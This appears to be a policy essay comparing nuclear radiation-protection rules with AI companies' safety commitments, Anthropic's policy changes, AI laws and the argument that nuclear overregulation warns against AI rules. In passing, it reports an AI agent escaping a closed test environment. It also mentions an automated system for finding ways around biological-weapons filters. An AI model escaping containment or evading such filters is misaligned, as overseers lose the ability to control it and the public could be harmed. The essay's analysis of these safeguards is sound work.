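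AI's record is closer to nuclear power's if we look only at the safeguards in use. Anthropic's filters became cheaper and more accurate while its promises about the future weakened. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. The system was meant to find everything that participants in the company's public reward programme could. But AI models have become far more capable since 2023, whereas a reactor in 2007 was not much more dangerous than one in 1980. Weaker promises about future models therefore matter, because better safeguards may still leave more risk than before.

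### The collective-action argument

Anthropic defends version 3.0 mainly by arguing that the risk depends on every leading developer, so one company's restraint may achieve little. Suppose two companies are racing, and each one that slows down reduces the chance of a catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points. Each also considers losing ground as bad as a 2-point increase in that chance. Neither will slow down alone, because the 1.5-point reduction wouldn't make up for the lost ground. If both slow down, the chance falls by 3 points, which outweighs the lost ground for each company, so both would be better off under a rule that bound them equally.

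Anthropic also makes the familiar argument that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead, and adds that it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic is safer than whoever would replace it.

The argument is good against an unconditional promise to pause, but Anthropic's promise was already conditional. Version 3.0 changed the starting point. Previously, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do so or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what competitors are doing, the default has therefore shifted from caution to carrying on. ALARA is still structured like the old policy, because a nuclear plant's operator has to reduce doses unless it can show that a further reduction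 would be unreasonable.

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. They think the collective-action problem is real, and they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If the company had left the promise in place and later used the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They would rather have a company admit its constraints than retain a promise it won't follow.

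Williams and Freund still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible warning, and they don't expect the same reaction to a report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies a release anyway. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum number of safety staff, or board approval before releasing very capable models. The collective-action argument is a poor excuse for leaving these out, since neither would put the company far behind in the race.

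They also point out that a company blaming a collective-action problem should be campaigning hard for regulation. In February 2026, they thought Anthropic's efforts fell short of what its own argument required. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed much stronger laws.

### Law, customers and accidents

Nuclear rules are law and AI policies were voluntary, which explains why Anthropic could change its policy so quickly, but not why the most important changes to AI policies weakened them. Anthropic replaced its whole policy in a day, while the NRC took six and a half years to refuse three petitions. But a company can tighten its own policy just as quickly, as Anthropic did when it strengthened outside review two months after version 3.0.

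Nuclear rules probably tightened while AI commitments loosened partly because the required steps differed in size. A plant could comply with ALARA through a long series of small improvements, such as adding a shield one year and adopting a better cleaning method the next. Anthropic's policy required large improvements all at once, and at the higher levels the company might have had to stop because the security it needed did not yet exist. People will often accept a duty to keep improving gradually when they would abandon a promise to make all the improvements in one year.

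Passing costs on to customers may also have helped electric utilities establish cautious habits, but plants did not need it to maintain them, partly because keeping radiation doses low also saves on labour. For much of the industry's history, state regulators set electricity prices high enough to cover a utility's approved costs. Around half of American reactors later passed to companies that sold power at market prices, without that protection. Catherine Hausman (2014) studied these sales in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* and found no general decline in safety. Exelon, which sold much of its nuclear power in competitive markets, also placed a far higher value on avoiding doses than the NRC did.

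Competition between developers is a better explanation than the ability to pass on costs. A utility that spent an extra month on safety did not usually lose customers to another reactor. According to Amodei, leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the leader could lose its position after a similar delay. Money is not the immediate constraint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the documents for the company's share sale, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. He also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its own research.

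Accidents matter too. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required extensive changes to existing plants. Workers had to make many of them in radioactive areas, and the collective dose per reactor rose by about a third in a year. In the longer term, though, the accident persuaded utilities that a disaster at any plant could ruin them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which compares plants' performance, including workers' doses, and puts pressure on the worst. Utilities could share safety lessons freely because they mostly didn't compete with one another.

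AI companies loosened their policies before they had experienced anything comparable. They became more cautious in the second half of 2026, and OpenAI's pause that September followed an AI agent's escape from a closed test environment. Anthropic had also temporarily changed its pace by then. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Incidents can prompt a company to slow down temporarily, but it is still unclear whether they will produce anything as durable as the nuclear operators' institute.

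### When crossing a threshold is expensive

Anthropic also said it introduced version 3.0 because the old policy discouraged candour. If crossing a threshold could force a company to stop, its staff had a strong reason to conclude that the company hadn't crossed it. Nuclear plants have less room for this bias because a worker's badge gives a reading in rem, and the 5 rem limit applies regardless of what the employer wants, whereas an AI company has to interpret ambiguous evidence about its own models.

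Events later in 2026 allow a rough test. The remaining threshold for AI research is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, due in substantial part to AI itself. In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators showed progress accelerating by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

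On 10 November, in an amendment to its share-sale documents, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. This is a cautious way to apply a threshold, because the research behind a trend has already happened by the time the trend is obvious. In an earlier amendment, Anthropic had admitted that it failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

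The declaration fits the theory about incentives. Under version 3.0, crossing this threshold commits Anthropic mainly to pursuing goals on its own safety roadmap, and the company declared it crossed without waiting for proof. However, its models had also improved greatly since February, so it might have said the same under the old policy. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic made the declaration in a filing, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its news or policy pages. A company selling shares can face legal claims if it misleads investors, which may have encouraged more candour than a voluntary safety policy could. Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and redactions kept METR from publishing some of the forecasts.

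### Laws, government access and a delayed training run

Some voluntary policies have since become law. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

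These laws make it harder for developers to break their commitments, but not much harder to weaken them. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission. Anthropic also meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so the law does not necessarily enforce everything in its better-known policy. The NRC can shut down a reactor, whereas the maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its November share sale (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*).

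The federal government has constrained AI companies far more than SB 53 has, with less law behind its actions. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited an initial release at the government's request. Because officials make up these requirements case by case, developers can't plan for them and the public can't tell what level of risk the government is accepting.

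In late November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company's collective-action argument had seemed to rule out such a delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and related projects.

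Anthropic's delay shows that a leading company can slow down alone, at least briefly, and investors did not seem to mind. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, since investors may have taken the announcement as a sign that Anthropic felt comfortably ahead. The delay's effect on safety may also be small. The AI Futures Project (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues, and outsiders can't easily tell how much work has stopped.

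Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". He wants legislation to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside AI companies, and to limit how fast AI can improve itself. РБК's *Глава Anthropic Дарио Амодеи назвал пять принципов для «ограничения скорости» самосовершенствования ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, says he proposed a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days after a developer trains a new frontier model. The closest measure Anthropic has adopted on its own is an experimental 14-day wait before it uses such a model for capabilities research. The difference roughly indicates how much more caution the company is willing to accept if its competitors have to accept it too.

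Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of these proposals but is sceptical of the strategy behind them. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers, so competitors copy them. He acknowledges that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that competitors copy the speed as well as the safety practices, which is not worth it if even the best practices are inadequate. The record so far supports both views. Eleven other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, but the frameworks did not stop the race, and competition then became the main reason for weakening them.

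### AI competition as a reason to relax nuclear rules

Competition over AI now influences radiation protection policy. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC lists "global competition in the development of advanced, energy-intensive technologies like artificial intelligence" and a declared national energy emergency among its reasons for urgency. Data centres need electricity, and the executive order behind the proposal sets a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050.

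Anthropic worries that a rival developer will overtake it, whereas the NRC is responding to a government that fears losing to other countries. Nuclear plants themselves gain little in that race by letting their workers receive higher doses. Still, in both cases someone has decided that falling behind would be worse than giving up some of the caution in the existing rules.

Binding law did not stop the government from proposing to remove ALARA once competition became a national priority, but it required the NRC to publish its reasons and an estimate of the savings, and to invite objections, before changing anything. Anthropic also explained its reasons for version 3.0, but it did so on the day the new policy took effect.

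## The overregulated-nuclear-power argument against AI regulation

Opponents of AI regulation cite nuclear power as a warning. They argue that cautious rules crippled nuclear power and that people died from the pollution of the coal plants that ran instead. They fear that AI regulators will repeat the mistake. The NRC also cites AI as a reason to speed up its nuclear reforms.

### Who makes the argument

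The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of this argument. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that people invented the precautionary principle to stop the spread of civilian nuclear power, and that this was perhaps the West's worst mistake in his lifetime. He also wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". In an essay published a few months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he urged companies to build AI aggressively and warned governments not to let the largest companies use exaggerated risks to shut out competitors.

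American officials have used parts of the argument. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat* (2025), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that the regulations of the 1970s had become "an ever-tightening ratchet". He pointed out that 30 American nuclear plants were operating at the end of 1972 and 55 more were under construction, whereas companies had built only three reactors in the past 30 years. He wanted "pro-innovation" rules for new technologies but did not directly compare AI rules with nuclear ones. Two months earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that overregulation could prevent an AI industrial revolution (Fortune, 2025).

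The Washington Examiner's 2026 opinion piece *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday’s nuclear power opposition* blames bureaucrats for ending the construction of reactors and asks, "Will the same thing happen with AI?" It mainly argues against a proposed federal moratorium on new data centres.

Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Cautious rules made nuclear power too expensive to build.
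2. Coal plants ran instead, and their pollution killed people.
3. AI promises benefits on a similar scale.
4. Cautious AI rules will therefore cost lives too.

### Did cautious rules make reactors expensive?

Radiation protection adopted its cautious defaults in the 1950s, before utilities ordered most American reactors, so LNT was already in use during the boom that Kratsios describes. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, reports that costs had been falling quickly but began rising quickly in the late 1960s and 1970s. ALARA entered American regulations in the 1970s, so it could have contributed to the rise, but much else changed in that decade.

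The most detailed study of the causes is *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020). It found that the cost of American plants per unit of capacity rose by a factor of about 2.15 each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a design didn't lower costs, and in three of the four most common designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

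For one of these designs, 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. A 1988 government cost database attributed this to a proliferation of safety rules and the industry's reaction to them, but also to rework, designs that weren't ready when construction began, and low morale. These causes made one another worse, and Eash-Gates and colleagues do not estimate how much each contributed to the plant's total cost.

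They did attempt such a breakdown for the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of the increase to inspections and other safety oversight that interfered with work on site, about 30% to research and redesign, and most of the rest to a decline in workers' productivity that no rule directly required. In a survey at six plants, for example, workers blamed 27% of their unproductive time on missing materials and tools. If the building's cost rose from 100 to 220, removing the share due to safety interference would leave it at 184.

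The 30% could easily understate the effect of safety rules, because some of the redesign was also for safety and some of the lost productivity may have been an indirect result of regulation. The newer building, for example, has a steel shell five times thicker, as part of a design that cools the reactor in an emergency with less help from operators. But the building accounts for only 3–4% of a plant's cost, and the split may be different elsewhere in the plant. The first step of the argument is partly right, but this evidence falls far short of showing that regulation killed nuclear power.

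Delay itself was expensive. Interest made up about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun a decade later. If other construction costs stayed the same, that change alone would raise the total by 86%. A utility could therefore lose more from a rule that changed halfway through construction than from a stricter rule it knew about from the start.

Very little of this concerns LNT or ALARA. The costly requirements were mostly meant to prevent accidents and prove the quality of concrete, steel and welds, and a plant would still have needed them even if a millirem were harmless. LNT may have supported some of them indirectly, because it raises the estimated number of deaths from a large release. ALARA added costs too, but the NRC expects its whole 2026 package to save the industry only $9.53 million a year. Even if that estimate leaves out a lot, it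 is hard to blame ALARA for the end of reactor construction.

### South Korea and the dispute over costs

If cautious radiation rules were enough to make reactors unaffordable, they should have done so everywhere. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected overnight costs, which leave out interest, for 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all reactors ever built. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

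Jessica Lovering and Ted Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power. The institute's summary of the study, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, describes the United States as an outlier and reports that South Korea's costs fell continuously. South Korea began by importing large reactors instead of developing its own, and a single utility designs, builds and runs its plants.

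South Korea built cheaper reactors while keeping LNT. It is a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which includes ALARA, and it uses the same international system of radiation protection as other nuclear countries. This suggests that a country can keep LNT and ALARA and still build reactors at a reasonable price. Korean regulators may have applied these rules less strictly than American regulators did, so the comparison doesn't show that the Americans behaved sensibly.

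But the Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility and nobody had independently audited them, as Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) point out in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*. They also object that the study left out interest, which makes a plant that takes ten years to build cost more than one that takes five. For France, they calculate that the study used €73 billion when the overnight cost was €83 billion and the full cost, with interest, was €106 billion. In their reading, costs rose from the 1970s onwards in almost every country except South Korea.

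If Koomey and colleagues are right, South Korea is a weaker counterexample, but Andreessen's case doesn't get much stronger. Rising costs under many different regulators suggest a cause in the technology itself. Koomey and colleagues contrast reactors, which workers assemble on site over many years, with solar panels, which get cheaper as factories make more of them. Arguing against Andreessen, the economist John Quiggin (2023) called solar power the best single example in favour of techno-optimism. He noted that the world was adding around 400 gigawatts of it a year, almost as much as the total capacity of all nuclear plants.

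Countries that build reactors more cheaply don't seem to have done so by abandoning regulation. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) credits "appropriate governing frameworks" for lower costs in France, Japan and South Korea. *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that stronger regulation and domestic supply chains could be the key to making nuclear power more affordable.

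### How many lives did nuclear power save?

The evidence for the second step is stronger. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimates that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009. Kharecha and Hansen multiplied the electricity that reactors generated by the difference in deaths per terawatt-hour between nuclear power and the fuels it replaced, using about 29 deaths for coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.07 for nuclear power. They assumed that without reactors, coal would have supplied about 95% of that electricity and gas the rest.

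A typical large reactor with a capacity of one gigawatt, running 90% of the time, generates about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. Their figures then give:

| Fuel the reactor replaces | Deaths prevented per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | about 225 | 56 to 900 |
| Gas | about 22 | 5 to 88 |

The choice of which fuel nuclear power is assumed to replace matters even more than the fourfold uncertainty in each direction. After other researchers criticised the study, *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) denied that the study had presumed nuclear power was the only major alternative to fossil fuels. Coal was a reasonable guess for the period studied, because wind and solar supplied very little electricity then, but it would be a poor guess for a reactor that opens in 2040.

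Kharecha and Hansen also used a figure based on LNT to estimate that nuclear power had caused about 4,900 deaths, a total they suspected was much too high. So even under the model that critics blame for holding back nuclear power, it looks hundreds of times safer than coal. A government that took LNT seriously and compared the two fuels would have built more reactors.

However, existing plants prevented those 1.84 million deaths while operating under cautious rules. Andreessen's argument depends on how many deaths reactors would have prevented if excessive caution hadn't stopped companies from building them. If 100 unbuilt reactors would each have replaced coal for 30 years, they would have prevented about 675,000 deaths. Overcautious rules would account for 225,000 of those deaths if they stopped a third of the reactors, and LNT and ALARA would account for about 6,750 if they stopped one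 in a hundred. Nobody knows the right fraction, and some cancelled reactors would have replaced nothing, because utilities had overestimated demand for electricity.

Some versions of the argument use much larger numbers. *Regulations based on vibes don't work*, an opinion piece, calls the failure to expand nuclear power a great moral tragedy and cites more than 8 million deaths a year from fossil-fuel pollution. But much of that pollution comes from vehicles, factories and homes rather than power plants. In the 2000s nuclear power supplied about 15% of the world's electricity and prevented an estimated 76,000 deaths a year, while coal supplied 40%. Replacing all of that coal with nuclear power would have prevented roughly 200,000 more deaths a year, with the same fourfold uncertainty. Even a tenth as many deaths would be a terrible result of a bad rule, so the argument does not depend on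 the exaggerated figure.

### Does the lesson carry over to AI?

AI developers face much lighter rules than reactor builders. A nuclear plant needs a licence to operate, whereas California's SB 53 mainly holds large developers to safety frameworks that they write themselves. The closest thing to licensing has been the federal action that made Anthropic briefly withdraw two models in June 2026. Good estimates of what these rules cost are hard to find, but they have not produced anything like the collapse in reactor orders. AI progress has sped up, and investors are still eager to fund the leading companies. Opponents of regulation can reply that nuclear rules were also light at first, and that their warning is about what AI rules might become.

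The costs of complying with AI rules also accumulate differently, because a utility pays for inspections and rework at every site, whereas an AI developer tests a model once and then runs as many copies as it likes. If compliance costs $100 million and the model answers 100 million requests a day for a year, the cost is about a quarter of a cent per request. A small company with a million requests a day would pay 27 cents per request for the same compliance, which could put it out of business. Andreessen's warning about rules that protect the largest companies is therefore more convincing than his comparison with nuclear power. That warning supports rules that exempt small developers, as SB 53 largely does.

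The harm a rule does also depends on what it delays. A reactor that nobody builds supplies no electricity, but if a regulator delays the newest AI model, people can still use the previous one. Suppose AI saves 5 million lives a year and each new model would increase that by 5%, or 250,000. Delaying a new model by 90 days would then lead to about 62,000 more deaths, compared with 1.2 million if the delay postponed all of AI's benefits. To offset the smaller loss, the delay would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 130,000, or the chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people by 0.6 percentage points. A delay that achieves nothing would not meet either threshold, but Andreessen's claim that any slowdown leads to deaths leaves out the deaths a slowdown could prevent.

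A moratorium on data centres is a better match for what happened to reactors. It would limit computing power for every purpose, from drug discovery to homework, and do little to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. The Washington Examiner piece's argument is stronger against that proposal than it would be against safety tests for a few of the most capable models.

The argument that nuclear power was overregulated is persuasive largely because the alternative to a heavily regulated reactor was a coal plant, which was dirtier and less strictly regulated. In AI, the closest equivalent to coal is the less careful rival that companies cite when they argue against pausing unless others do too. Whether strict American rules would move research to such a rival abroad depends on how far ahead American companies are and what other governments do. Neither can be determined from the history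 of nuclear power.

AI companies would probably also recover faster than the nuclear industry from a bad rule once it was repealed. They release new models every few months, while building a reactor often takes ten to twenty years, and an industry that stops building loses its skilled workers and suppliers. Repeal would not help the patients who had died in the meantime. But excessive leniency could do permanent damage on a much larger scale, since nobody can recall a model whose weights are public, and the damage from an AI catastrophe, unlike that from a reactor accident, has no known upper limit.

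### Opposite lessons from the same history

Some people blame nuclear power's decline more on accidents and lost trust than on rules. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, the costs of American plants under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident "went through the roof" afterward. These plants made up about a third of the country's fleet. Koomey and colleagues caution against overstating the accident's effect, because 40% of American plant cancellations came before it. The accident also raised costs partly by prompting new rules, which makes it hard to separate the effects of accidents and rules.

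Japan is a clearer case. Kharecha and Hansen report that in the fiscal year after Fukushima, its nuclear output fell by 63% and its fossil-fuel output rose by 26%. Looser rules might have allowed more reactors, but one more major accident could have closed many of them. Even someone who cares only about deaths from coal should therefore want enough caution to prevent an accident that turns the public against nuclear power. An AI company that wants light regulation has a similar interest in preventing the first AI disaster.

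Strict oversight may also have helped existing plants stay open. American reactors still supplied about 20% of the country's electricity in 2019, forty years after Three Mile Island. This explanation is plausible, but nobody can test whether the plants would have closed under weaker oversight. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, argues that AI companies are "hostages of one another", as nuclear operators were, and could learn from how those operators regulated themselves.

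Others want governments to require caution. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that OpenAI's former safety lead wants releases of frontier models to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) draws on the early nuclear era to argue for clear federal AI rules, partly to help the United States stay ahead in AI.

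The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, opposes using AI to justify weaker nuclear regulation. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) defend LNT and ALARA against their critics and argue that AI's demand for power is weakening nuclear safety. They warn that talk of an AI arms race will skew cost-benefit analysis towards accepting more public exposure to radiation. The institute adds in *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* that reactors can't safely be built fast enough to keep pace with AI.

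The NRC's 2026 proposal partly supports them, because its analysis never calculates the health effects of any extra dose. But the proposal also keeps a linear model and the main dose limits. The institute is less convincing when it questions, in *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry*, whether AI is useful enough to justify the risk, because AI models have become much more capable since then. The argument about timing is stronger, because a reactor that opens in the late 2030s would come too late to help anyone win a race that companies measure in months.

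An editorial reprinted in the Iron Mountain Daily News as *US can't compete in AI age without more energy sources* (2026) makes the opposite case, calling the science behind the radiation rule "mushy, at best". It also complains that coal plants face no radiation standards, even though they release far more radioactive material to the public than nuclear plants do. If that is true, the problem is how the law treats coal, because LNT assigns the same risk to a millirem from either source.

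### The version that survives

A narrower argument is still convincing. A regulator can cause deaths if it counts only the harm its rules prevent and ignores what people will use instead, which is a form of the tunnel vision that Breyer described. The danger is greatest when rules keep changing after companies have invested, or restrict ordinary uses along with dangerous ones. This is a good argument against a blanket moratorium on data centres and unpredictable federal demands to withdraw models. It also gives anyone proposing a delay a reason to estimate the losses it will cause.

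The claim that nuclear power was overregulated is a poor argument against testing the most capable AI models or requiring safeguards for them. Nuclear power became expensive for many reasons, and the linear no-threshold (LNT) model was at most a minor one. South Korea built reactors under cautious rules. Opponents of safety rules for frontier AI have to show that those particular rules would cause more harm than they prevent, and they can't show this by pointing to what happened to American reactors.
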